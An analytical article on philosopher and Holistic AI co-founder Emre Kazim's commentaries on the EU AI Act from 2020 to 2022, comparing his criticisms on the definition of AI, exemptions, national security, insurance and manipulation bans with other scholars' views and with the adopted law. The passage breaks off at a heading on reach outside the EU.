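# Emre Kazim on the EU AI Act and how firms can comply with it

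## Kazim's first responses to EU plans for AI law, 2020 and 2021

Emre Kazim is a philosopher by training and a co-founder of Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for auditing and governing artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2020 he has commented, nearly always with co-authors, on the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive and binding law on AI. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and places most of its duties on the riskier systems it still permits. It became law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 in June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the main governance schemes, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. Kazim made his main comments while the law was still a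 plan or a draft.

Kazim has a degree in chemistry and a doctorate in philosophy. According to Holistic AI's biography of him, *Emre Kazim*, he then worked on AI ethics in the computer science department of University College London (UCL). He met Adriano Koshiyama there, in 2018 according to International Curators Forum's *Emre Kazim*, and the two founded Holistic AI in 2020. He therefore had a commercial stake in AI law as well as an academic one. A legal duty to document and check AI systems creates customers for a firm that helps with that work. But Holistic AI was also a start-up, and the cost of regulation is harder for start-ups to bear than for large firms, so Kazim had commercial reasons both to favour regulation and to be wary of it.

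### How a Commission plan becomes law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU legislation. The Council, which represents member state governments, and the directly elected Parliament then amend the draft, and both must agree on the final text. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that this procedure also includes informal compromise behind closed doors.

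The process of making the AI Act took more than four years. The Commission set out its options in a white paper on 19 February 2020, consulted on them, and proposed a regulation on 21 April 2021. On 29 November 2021 the country chairing the Council circulated a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), labelled "Presidency compromise text". A reading list from the European Parliament dates the Council's call for the law to December 2022 and Parliament's negotiating position to June 2023. Kazim and his co-authors responded separately to the white paper, the proposal and the compromise text.

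### What the Commission proposed in April 2021

In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the European Commission said the law was meant to keep AI systems safe and consistent with fundamental rights, and to give firms legal certainty and a single market in place of differing national rules. The Commission chose a regulation because a regulation applies directly in every member state.

Under the proposal, a system counted as AI if it generated outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people had set, and if its developers had used at least one technique listed in an annex. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) recounts that the list comprised machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. Townsend argued in *Decoding the Proposed EU AI Act* that the definition's imprecision would let developers escape the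 law, since a system built with none of the listed techniques fell outside it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, by contrast, thought that the list covered some features of most software.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted systems that met the definition into four tiers of risk, named unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The top tier consisted of four prohibitions: two on manipulation, one on social scoring by public authorities, and one, with exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. In the limited tier, people had to be told if they were dealing with a chatbot, if a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, or if an image or recording was a deep fake. The minimal tier carried no duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial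 Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, put the vast majority of AI systems in the minimal tier and gave spam filters and video games as examples.

Most of the proposal's articles dealt with high-risk systems. A system counted as high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed an outside check under EU safety law, such as certain medical devices or machines. It also counted as high-risk if it served a sensitive purpose in one of eight areas, among them education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The Commission could later add uses within these areas but could not add a ninth.

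The duties fell mainly on the provider, the firm or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider had to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the system went on sale, the provider had to show that it met these requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. This method comes from EU product safety law, under which manufacturers put the CE mark on toys and lifts.

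For nearly all systems in the eight areas, the provider would carry out this assessment alone. Only biometric identification would require a notified body, an independent organisation, typically a private certification firm, that a member state has accredited for such checks. Even then, the provider could do without one once harmonised standards existed. These are European technical standards that standards organisations write at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to have met the matching requirements. For products such as medical devices, the AI requirements would become part of the assessment the product already had to pass.

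Suppose a software firm trains a program on past job applications to rank new candidates, and a private employer licenses it. The program meets the proposal's definition of AI because it uses machine learning. The proposed ban on social scoring does not apply, because it covered only public authorities. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a public employer that scored candidates' trustworthiness from their social media posts might well have broken the ban. Employment is one of the eight high-risk areas, so the program is a high-risk system and the software firm is its provider. The firm must therefore meet all the requirements above. The proposal would also let it process data on, say, ethnicity to check whether the rankings discriminate, which data protection law otherwise restricts. No outside body examines the tool before it goes on sale. Instead, the firm assesses its own work, affixes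 the CE mark, and enters the tool in a public EU database along with the instructions for use. The employer's main duties are to follow those instructions, monitor the tool's performance and tell the provider about new risks.

Small changes to the facts can change the obligations. If the tool interviews candidates through a chatbot, the provider must also design it so that candidates know they are talking to a machine. If it infers emotions from video, the employer has to tell the candidates. An employer that builds the tool for its own use also becomes a provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A spam filter on the recruiter's inbox stays in the minimal tier, even though it also sorts applicants' messages.

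### "Lack of Vision", 2020

Kazim first commented on the EU's plans before any of this detail existed. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 had two themes, an "ecosystem of excellence" to encourage investment in AI and an "ecosystem of trust" to regulate it. *Comments on the European Commission White Paper on AI* (2020), a blog post from the following month, summarises the regulatory half. The Commission would split AI applications into high and low risk according to their sector and intended use. High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and human oversight, while makers of low-risk applications could choose to seek a similar certification. The Commission was considering an "objective prior conformity assessment" to check high-risk applications. A legal briefing on Mondaq explained that this could mean testing,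 inspecting or certifying an application, and perhaps examining its algorithms and training data.

In *Lack of Vision*, Kazim and Koshiyama (2020) surveyed the white paper's five sections and then examined three themes: regulatory signalling, the risk-based approach and auditing styles. In the abstract, they call the white paper, and EU strategy at large, ambiguous and lacking in vision. They expected the EU to become less competitive in developing AI products and services if nothing changed. They also correctly predicted that the white paper would form the core of later EU law. The risk-based approach, most of the list of requirements and the idea of an assessment before sale all reappeared in the 2021 proposal, though with four risk tiers instead of two.

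The abstract does not explain its charge of ambiguity, but other readers had a similar impression. *High-risk AI*, by the law firm CMS, found high-level ideas in the white paper but little detail on what a regulation would look like. Nathalie Smuha, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, subtitled her article on the subject, *Europe's approach to AI governance*, "time for a vision". Still, a white paper exists to put options up for consultation, so vagueness is a lesser fault there than in a statute. The forecast about competitiveness has less support. Uncertainty about future rules can deter investment, but the abstract does not estimate this effect or weigh it against the drawbacks of fixing detailed rules too early.

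### The 2021 paper on the proposal

Kazim and Koshiyama responded to the April 2021 proposal in a white paper written with Charles Kerrigan, a lawyer at CMS. *EU Proposed AI Legal Framework* (2021) is friendlier in tone than the 2020 comment. Its abstract calls the draft's publication a milestone in the debate on regulation. The paper summarises the risk tiers, which the authors "take to be the kernel of the legislation", and offers first thoughts on what they regard as strategic points of contention. The first takeaway concerns innovation.

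The risk tiers are arguably the core of the law. A hiring tool and a spam filter may use similar statistics, and only the tier explains why the hiring tool's maker must build a whole compliance system while the spam filter's maker has no obligations. A firm that wants to know what the law will cost must first find its system's tier. But it can't learn from the tier how accurate the system must be or how much oversight is enough.

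In *Proposed EU AI Act*, their commentary on the compromise text, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) recall that the 2021 paper called for an exemption for research and development. They add that its criticisms of the measures to support innovation had mostly gone unanswered. Those measures included regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and help for small firms. The requested exemption addressed a real gap in the proposal. A provider's duties applied to systems on their way to the market or into use, which suggests that pure research lay outside the law, but the proposal did not make this clear, so a university laboratory would have had to rely on its own reading. The Council's draft of November 2021 contained a research exemption. Kazim and colleagues welcomed it without claiming credit, and the timing alone does not show that their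 paper influenced it.

Holistic AI offers the 2021 paper for download on a page of its website titled *EU Proposed AI Legal Framework*, which also invites visitors to book a demonstration of the company's product. The paper thus serves as marketing as well as policy comment. This is common among firms that advise on regulation and is not evidence against the paper's arguments.

### A legal critique from the same year

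Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius analysed the same proposal in detail but had different concerns. Veale taught law at UCL, Kazim's university, and Zuiderveen Borgesius was a professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They approved of the tiers, the decision to include prohibitions, and the public database, but they worried about what would happen to a system after the law had put it in a tier.

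For high-risk systems, the two scholars expected the real rules to come from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations that the proposal never named. Providers could in theory interpret the legal requirements themselves, but following a harmonised standard is cheaper and safer, so the people who wrote the standards would decide what "sufficiently" good data or oversight meant. These organisations had no experience with fundamental rights. Consumer groups lack the money to take part in their work, and Parliament has no binding veto over the result. Providers would then assess themselves against these standards. Because the Commission hoped to have the standards ready before the law applied, the scholars thought the special notified bodies for AI, which the proposal regulated at length, might never have any work.

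The two scholars also doubted that the prohibitions would stop much. The bans on manipulation required both an intention to distort someone's behaviour and a likelihood of physical or psychological harm, and few vendors would admit to such an intention. They thought one of the Commission's examples, an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, bordered on the fantastical.

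Their most surprising conclusion was that the Act might deregulate more than it regulated. When an EU law fully harmonises a field, member states may no longer set stricter rules in it. The proposal laid down harmonised rules for AI systems in general, which it defined very broadly, but imposed duties on only a small share of them. A government that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of ordinary AI products, for example, might be unable to, even though the EU had no rule on the matter. The scholars were confident that this would apply to the sale of AI systems but less sure about their use. In a case about tobacco packaging, the EU's Court of Justice had avoided a similar outcome by reading a directive as harmonising only certain aspects of its subject. That directive's text stated this limit explicitly, which the AI proposal's text did not.

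The Commission saw the same feature as a strength, since firms would deal with one set of rules instead of 27. Giving systems outside the high-risk list the same freedom across the EU does little harm if they really are harmless, but if the list has gaps, the proposal would have stopped national governments from filling them.

Like Kazim and his co-authors, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the EU's plans unclear. They also worried that firms adapting a general-purpose AI service could take on a provider's duties without the capacity to meet them. But Kazim's 2020 comment warned of lost competitiveness and his 2021 paper put innovation first, while the two lawyers asked what the law would do for the people on whom firms use AI.

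The scholars thought the proposal offered very little to a candidate whom the hiring tool had wrongly rejected. It gave her no right to complain to the authority in charge or to sue the provider or the employer for breaking the Act. Under EU data protection law she could both complain and go to court, and such complaints have led to some of the most important judgments against large technology firms. The authorities would have to find violations largely through reports from the firms themselves. The Commission estimated that the whole task would need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff in each member state, which the scholars called "dangerously optimistic". As one possible model, they pointed to the EU's rules on illegal timber, under which an authority that receives well-founded concerns from outside groups should try to inspect the trader.

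## The 2022 paper on what counts as AI and who is exempt

The commentary on the Council's compromise text, published online in *AI and Ethics* on 27 June 2022, has eight authors. According to its note on contributions, four of them led the writing: Kazim, the legal scholar Osman Güçlütürk of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, Denise Almeida of UCL and Charles Kerrigan. They wrote for policy-makers and lawyers who already knew the first draft and wanted to follow its progress. About half of the paper condenses the Council's own list of main changes, and the rest comments on the changes they thought most significant.

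The draft they read was unfinished. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, had gathered written comments from 18 member states but had time to rework only the first seven articles and three annexes. The Council noted in the draft's introduction that Articles 8 to 22, which contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems, had yet to be reworked. The paper is therefore mainly about which systems the law covers and how it classifies them.

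### The definition of AI

The 2021 proposal's definition of AI covered software built with any technique listed in an annex, which several governments found too wide. Ireland worried, in comments collected in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. The Council redrafted the definition to exclude traditional software that people do not normally regard as AI. Under the new definition, an AI system (i) receives data and inputs from machines or people, (ii) infers how to achieve a given set of human-defined objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling" with the listed techniques, and (iii) generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. The redraft left the list of techniques unchanged.

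Kazim and colleagues thought one could still read this definition as all-encompassing. They could not see why the Council had dropped the word "software", which they considered an accurate name for the source of the risks. They wanted a definition based on the features that distinguish AI from traditional software, because other laws already mostly regulate traditional software.

A simple credit score is a good test of the definition. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have relied on for a long time. From records of past loans, a computer finds the weights b that best predict who defaulted. It then gives each new applicant a probability of default,

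p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where x₁, x₂ and so on stand for facts such as income and missed payments. The weights then stay fixed until someone refits them.

The 2021 proposal covered this score, because the annex listed both supervised machine learning and statistical approaches. The compromise text also covered it, because the computer learns the weights from data, the result is a model, and the annex still listed statistics. If any credit-scoring software counts as traditional, this does, so the redraft failed to exclude traditional software as intended, and the paper's main criticism was sound. Its complaint about the word "software" matters less, since nobody in practice runs the listed techniques without a computer.

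A year later, the Council's December 2022 position went further, covering only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, opposed narrowing the definition because many systems that already have serious consequences for people would escape the law.

Article 3(1) of the adopted Act contains no list of techniques. It now defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The phrase "machine-based" roughly restores what the authors had found missing, though it covers hardware as well as software. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, draws the distinction they had asked for between AI, which can infer, and systems that only execute rules written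 by people. The credit score is AI by that test because its weights come from data, whereas a scorecard whose points loan officers had chosen by hand would not be. The bank's score still counts as AI if its weights stay fixed, because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional.

The Commission then made the answer less certain. Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), this could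 remove many consumer credit and insurance underwriting systems from the Act's scope. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, says it helped persuade the Commission to adopt a narrower reading. It argues that such models are interpretable and do not evolve after deployment, though the second point matters little legally if adaptiveness is optional.

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reads paragraph 45 the other way, arguing that it excludes regression only as an aid to optimisation. The paragraph distinguishes adjustments that make a computation run better from adjustments to a decision-making model, and a score that helps decide who gets a loan belongs with the latter. The organisation also calls it bizarre that the Commission treats a method's long use as a sign that it is "basic data processing".

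The civil liberties group has the better argument. The European Commission describes basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, and a fitted regression involves both. Its examples of excluded optimisation are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, which have little in common with lending. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a numerical score based on payment behaviour and income as an example of a high-risk system, without mentioning the method used to produce it. But neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Four years after the commentary, a bank still cannot be sure whether regression, one of the most common techniques in its industry, counts as AI.

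### General-purpose systems

The compromise text added an article on general-purpose AI, which a recital described as systems with generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering or translation. Supplying such a system would not by itself create any duties. A firm that marketed one under its own name for a regulated purpose, or built one into a regulated system, would take on the duties of a provider. For instance, a start-up that built a hiring tool on another company's language model would be responsible for the tool. Under the recital, the model's developer should cooperate "as appropriate", but the article did not require this.

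Kazim and colleagues welcomed this exemption because they found it hard to see how anyone could assess a system's impact on people without considering its use. Yet in the same paragraph they wrote that almost every controversial system builds on general-purpose AI and that the main risk is linked to it. They thought developers might be exempt from some major requirements, but that someone should monitor these systems throughout their lifecycle. They even suggested that general-purpose AI may be the right place to regulate, since so many other systems derive from it.

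Part of this tension comes from the authors' misreading of "AIA". Where the Council of the European Union wrote that the "AIA" should not apply to research, they inserted "Algorithm Impact Assessment" in brackets, and they then described the general-purpose exemption as an exemption from "AIAs". But the first paragraph of the Council's document spells out the abbreviation as "Artificial Intelligence Act, AIA", and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* uses it in that sense too. The Council was exempting general-purpose systems from the whole law, whereas the authors' reason for welcoming the exemption only justifies exempting them from assessments that depend on how a system is used. Later in the same paragraph, the authors clearly use "AIA" to mean the Act.

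Dividing the work can reconcile the two positions. A model's developer cannot know whether a hiring tool will treat applicants for nursing jobs fairly, but it can document how it trained the model, test for general weaknesses and pass on the results. A start-up that buys access to the model usually can't do any of this, which is why Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had worried about small firms inheriting a provider's duties. Kazim and colleagues came close to this solution but did not specify which duties should stay with the developer. They wrote that the subject deserved its own article.

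They also asked when a system counts as general-purpose. They thought software for making deep fakes does not, but the recital listed "audio/video generation" among the general functions. The objection was fair, because a supplier could have gained an exemption by describing its product vaguely. They were less careful when they wrote that nothing in the draft required a system to have an intended purpose. The draft defined "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use "for its intended purpose", so, read literally, it did not allow a system without one to be put into service.

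The Council had changed its approach before the paper came out. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, member states discussed a new text on 17 May 2022, four days before the journal accepted the commentary. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the position the Council adopted that December left the Commission to adapt the obligations later through implementing acts.

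The adopted Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the trained components on which AI systems run. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation and to inform firms that build the model into their own systems. Each of these duties has its own annex, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires them to assign responsibility for risk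 oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

The Commission has been able to enforce this chapter since August 2026. The law thus ended up much closer to the authors' suggestion about where to regulate than to the exemption they had welcomed. It also divides the work as described above, because a firm that turns a general model into a hiring tool still has the duties that depend on use. But only providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing risks, while the authors had wanted monitoring for all general-purpose systems.

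### Research and development

The research exemption, which Kazim and colleagues had requested in their 2021 white paper, had two parts. The law would not apply to systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It would also exempt other AI research, as long as that research did not lead to a system being put on the market or into service. Kazim and colleagues welcomed this for the sake of small firms as well as universities.

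They also warned that firms might present product development as research. An authority would find it hard to establish a system's sole purpose or to ensure that an exempt system never reached customers. They conceded that this warning "reads somewhat conspiratorial".

The exemption posed little danger for products on sale, because it ended once a system went on the market. Trials on real people were a more serious problem. A lender could have tested an experimental credit score on actual loan applicants, called the trial research, and affected their lives before selling anything. The adopted Act partly closes this gap. Article 2(6) still exempts systems that serve only research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product's launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. Authorities must still judge what counts as a sole purpose, which was the first difficulty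 the authors raised.

### An exemption for small firms

Kazim and colleagues wanted to extend the same treatment to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). They proposed a monetary threshold high enough to exempt most start-ups, but did not give a figure or say whether it should apply to turnover, funding or something else. They called the point critical because the draft seemed to imply that SMEs play a significant role in driving research and innovation. They added that this view reflected historic assumptions about how innovation happens, but did not explain how that supported an exemption.

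They dismissed the Council's own changes for small firms as inconsequential because it had only replaced "small-scale" with "SME". But this modest change gave medium-sized firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes and lower fees for conformity assessments. "Small-scale provider" meant a micro or small enterprise, which in EU usage has fewer than 50 staff, while an SME can have up to 249.

There is a good case for helping small firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with ten employees pays far more per customer than one with ten thousand, and heavy requirements can protect incumbents from competition. But the harm a system does has little to do with the size of its maker. Ten people can write a hiring tool that screens applicants for hundreds of employers. If their firm were exempt, a large employer could buy the tool without anyone having documented or tested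 it as the law requires. A threshold based on revenue would also fit poorly in a law that classifies systems by use.

Both the 2021 proposal and the compromise text already contained an exemption based on size, under which a credit-scoring system was not high-risk if a small provider built it for its own use. The final Act dropped this exemption, and its only exception for credit scoring is for detecting financial fraud, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines.

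Small firms got lighter duties instead. Under the adopted Act, SMEs may submit simplified technical documentation, and the smallest firms may also simplify parts of their quality management. For most firms the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for SMEs it is the lower of the two. These rules reduce the fixed costs while still protecting the people a system affects, so they address the paper's concern better than its own proposal would have.

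Four of the eight authors, including Kazim, listed Holistic AI as an affiliation, and the paper includes a statement that they "have no interests to declare". Readers could see the affiliations on the first page, and the company had commercial reasons both to support and to oppose the proposed exemption. Even so, people from a start-up who propose to exempt start-ups from a law should say plainly that they have an interest.

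### National security

The authors thought the exclusion of national security was perhaps the most significant change in the draft. The 2021 proposal had excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The Council added systems "developed or used exclusively" for national security, citing the EU treaty provision that makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

Kazim and colleagues objected that the term "national security" was extremely vague, and they expected each government to interpret it differently, which would undermine a law meant to apply uniformly. States might also use the exemption to deploy mass surveillance. Under the original draft, they argued, citizens could rely on bans, documentation and transparency, whereas with the exemption they would have to trust the state. Kazim and colleagues found it ironic that this had happened to one of the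 most citizen-centred proposals.

The complaint about vagueness is well founded, since the draft contained no definition. The recital made matters worse because it stated that a military system used for other purposes would come back under the law, but did not state the same for national security systems. A police force that borrowed an intelligence service's facial recognition software could at least have argued that the law did not apply, because the exemption covered systems developed *or* used for the excluded purpose.

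The authors overstated the contrast with other EU laws. They wrote that such laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), usually limit national security exemptions to specific scenarios. But the GDPR excludes all activities outside the scope of EU law, and national security is the example it gives. In their own conclusion, they describe the Council's approach as more in line with the GDPR. The treaty also limited the Council's options, although the Court of Justice had held in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The loss of trust is harder to judge because the authors offer no evidence of what citizens had expected of the first draft.

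Article 2(3) of the adopted Act keeps the exclusion and extends it to private contractors that do such work. The preamble now states that a system comes under the Act if anyone uses it, even temporarily, for other purposes such as law enforcement, or if a provider markets it for both national security and policing. A police force that borrows the facial recognition software must therefore follow the Act. But the Act still does not define national security. A government that classes the surveillance of a protest movement as a security matter can therefore claim the exemption, and someone would have to challenge that claim in court.

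## The 2022 paper on high-risk uses, manipulation and reach outside the EU

The rest of the commentary discusses which systems within the law's scope count as high-risk, which ones the law bans, and how far its rules apply outside the EU.

### Insurance and the high-risk list

In its draft of November 2021, the Council of the European Union expanded the list of high-risk uses in Annex III to include AI that controls digital infrastructure or pollution, and AI for insurance. It justified the insurance entry by the risk of financial exclusion and discrimination, and named premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment in a recital. It also removed one police use, crime analytics, from the list.

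Kazim and colleagues thought it right to include insurance, but asked whether the law would now have to list every high-risk application. They suspected that "high risk" was too broad in practice, and expected that the test would have to consider which task an AI performs, not just whether a process uses AI.

This contrast was a little unfair, because the draft already described most listed systems by their intended purpose. But a purpose can be broad. "Claims assessment" could cover both a program that decides whether to pay a claim and one that checks whether the customer has signed the form.

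Member states argued about which insurance uses to list until shortly before the Council adopted its position in December 2022, according to PYMNTS (2022). The final compromise covered only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the adopted Act kept that narrower scope. Insurance Business' *The EU's AI Act* reports that the compromise left other uses, such as customer service and fraud detection, to the sector's own legislation. In *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022), the federation Insurance Europe still complained that, apart from a narrow use in digital infrastructure, insurance was the only sector the Council had added without an impact assessment.

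It also gained a test based on tasks. Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
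- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it only prepares for an assessment.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their health or finances. The provider judges for itself whether the exception applies, but must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and show it to the authorities on request.

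Suppose a life insurer has two programs. One estimates each applicant's risk of death from age, smoking habits and medical history, and sets the premium. Annex III describes this use, and the insurer can't rely on the exception because the program profiles applicants. The other program sorts incoming claims into folders by type. The 2021 draft might have covered it, but the adopted entry does not mention claims, so the insurer doesn't need the exception for this program.

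If the second program instead sorts new applications, it contributes to risk assessment, and the exception starts to matter. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat classifying documents into predefined categories as a narrow procedural task. A program that files medical reports separately from bank details should therefore qualify. A program that sends applicants who seem unhealthy to a separate queue would be profiling them and would be high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk, according to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. An insurer that buys pricing and sorting as a single product can therefore keep the sorting outside the rules only if it is a genuinely separable component.

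The 2022 paper was therefore right that the task would matter, but the law still has to name each high-risk use. A car insurer can price policies with the same technique as the life insurer without taking on any of the high-risk duties. To deal with such gaps, the Commission must review the list every year. It may add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, and the adopted Act also lets it remove uses. A general test would leave fewer gaps, but a list lets the car insurer look up its position instead of guessing how a court would rule.

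It is less clear how the Act applies to the life insurer. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft that summer. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuaries, Hadjistyllis (2026) wrote that whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act would depend on these guidelines. This is uncertain partly because insurers often price with regression, and the Commission has left it unclear whether regression counts as AI.

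### Manipulation

The 2021 proposal banned systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The Council's draft changed the ban to cover systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour, and required harm to be "reasonably likely". A recital added that the harm could accumulate over time.

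Kazim and colleagues found the new wording as ambiguous as the old. They thought the word "reasonably" could add more doubt, although courts have long experience with it. Judges or regulators would eventually define it, but until then developers and users would be "in the dark". Kazim and colleagues suspected that the legislators could not be clearer because researchers had yet to do the conceptual and empirical work on manipulation.

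They gave too little weight to the word "effect". In the commentary, they treated the change from "intended to distort" to "materially distorting" only as an attempt at clarification. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected that few vendors would admit to an intention to distort behaviour, and under the Council's wording an authority no longer had to prove the maker's intent if it could show the system's effect on people.

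Its most useful contribution on manipulation is a set of four practical questions: what the system manipulates, when manipulation materially distorts behaviour, what qualifies as harm, and how algorithmic manipulation differs from traditional marketing or propaganda.

Article 5 of the adopted Act answers the first two. It bans subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The system thus manipulates the ability to decide, and the distortion is material if it changes the decision. This wording closely follows the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, so judges have more precedent than the authors feared. But when a technique is not subliminal, the word "purposefully" brings back some of the difficulty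 of proving intent.

It is hard to prove that one person would have decided differently, but easier to prove that some people in a group would have. Suppose a gambling app predicts when players are about to stop and offers them a bonus at that moment. The operator tests this on a random half of its players, and 45% of them keep playing, against 30% of the others. Leaving chance variation aside, the timing must have changed the decision of at least 15 in every 100 players, even though nobody can tell which ones. Article 5 covers groups as well as individuals, so an authority could try to rely on the operator's test. The authority would still have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that it caused harm.

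The Act dropped the words "physical or psychological" and requires "significant harm", which according to the preamble can include harm to financial interests, so the gambler's lost savings can count. They would not have counted on their own under the Council's draft, which left financial harm to consumer law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list considerations such as the harm's severity and reversibility, but set no amount. Freshfields and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in its *Prohibited practices*, both stress that each case needs its own assessment.

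The guidelines distinguish manipulation from marketing using the idea of "lawful persuasion", and the ban applies only to systems that go beyond it, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Persuasion is lawful if it is transparent and leaves people free to weigh accurate information. An ordinary advertisement for the gambling app passes this test. The timed bonus is a harder case, because players see the offer but not the reason it arrived at that moment. The question of how manipulation differs from propaganda is less fully answered. A misleading political message may change votes without causing significant harm to anyone in particular, and the Act mostly deals with systems meant to influence elections by classing them as high-risk.

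The paper's prediction about uncertainty proved largely accurate. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, two days before the Commission published its non-binding guidelines. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, contains a newer and much more exact ban. It prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Its preamble lists the body parts covered, excludes cartoonish depictions and gives examples of safeguards. Legislators could be this precise because an authority can inspect an image, but can only infer that someone would have decided differently without manipulation. This supports the view in the 2022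 paper that better drafting alone would not have fixed the ban on manipulation.

### Social scoring and vulnerable people

The Council extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private bodies, so a private employer that scored job candidates' trustworthiness from their social media posts would face the same rule as a public one. But it added a recital under which the ban "should not affect lawful evaluation practices" carried out for a specific purpose.

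Kazim and colleagues found this confusing because the recital seemed to imply that some social scoring within the ban could be lawful. They thought this was impossible, since the ban covers only scoring that leads to detrimental treatment.

They left out half of the test. To be banned, detrimental treatment also had to occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant has missed payments treats her unfavourably, but the context is related and the response is normally proportionate. The ban would be much more likely to apply to a life insurer that raised her premium because she had quarrelled with neighbours online. The recital makes sense as a reassurance to the bank, but it is poorly drafted. An evaluation is lawful only if the AI Act itself allows it, so the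 sentence cannot help anyone decide a doubtful case. The adopted Act kept both the extension to private bodies and a similar sentence in its preamble.

A separate ban covered systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The Council extended it to vulnerabilities due to a person's "social or economic situation". The authors called the addition useful because it would let regulators address unforeseen forms of manipulation, but warned that the phrase could be interpreted broadly and created significant legal uncertainty.

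Both points are fair, since everyone has a social and economic situation. The adopted Act narrows the phrase to a "specific" situation, and its preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. A firm still has to decide for itself whether the category includes, for example, someone who has just lost a job.

The 2022 paper overlooks a larger weakness in the Council's draft. A lender might use AI to find people who are deep in debt and sell them ruinous loans. The draft protected these borrowers as a group, but only against physical or psychological harm, so it did little about the financial loss they were most likely to suffer. The adopted Act closed this gap by changing the wording to "significant harm".

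### Reach outside the EU

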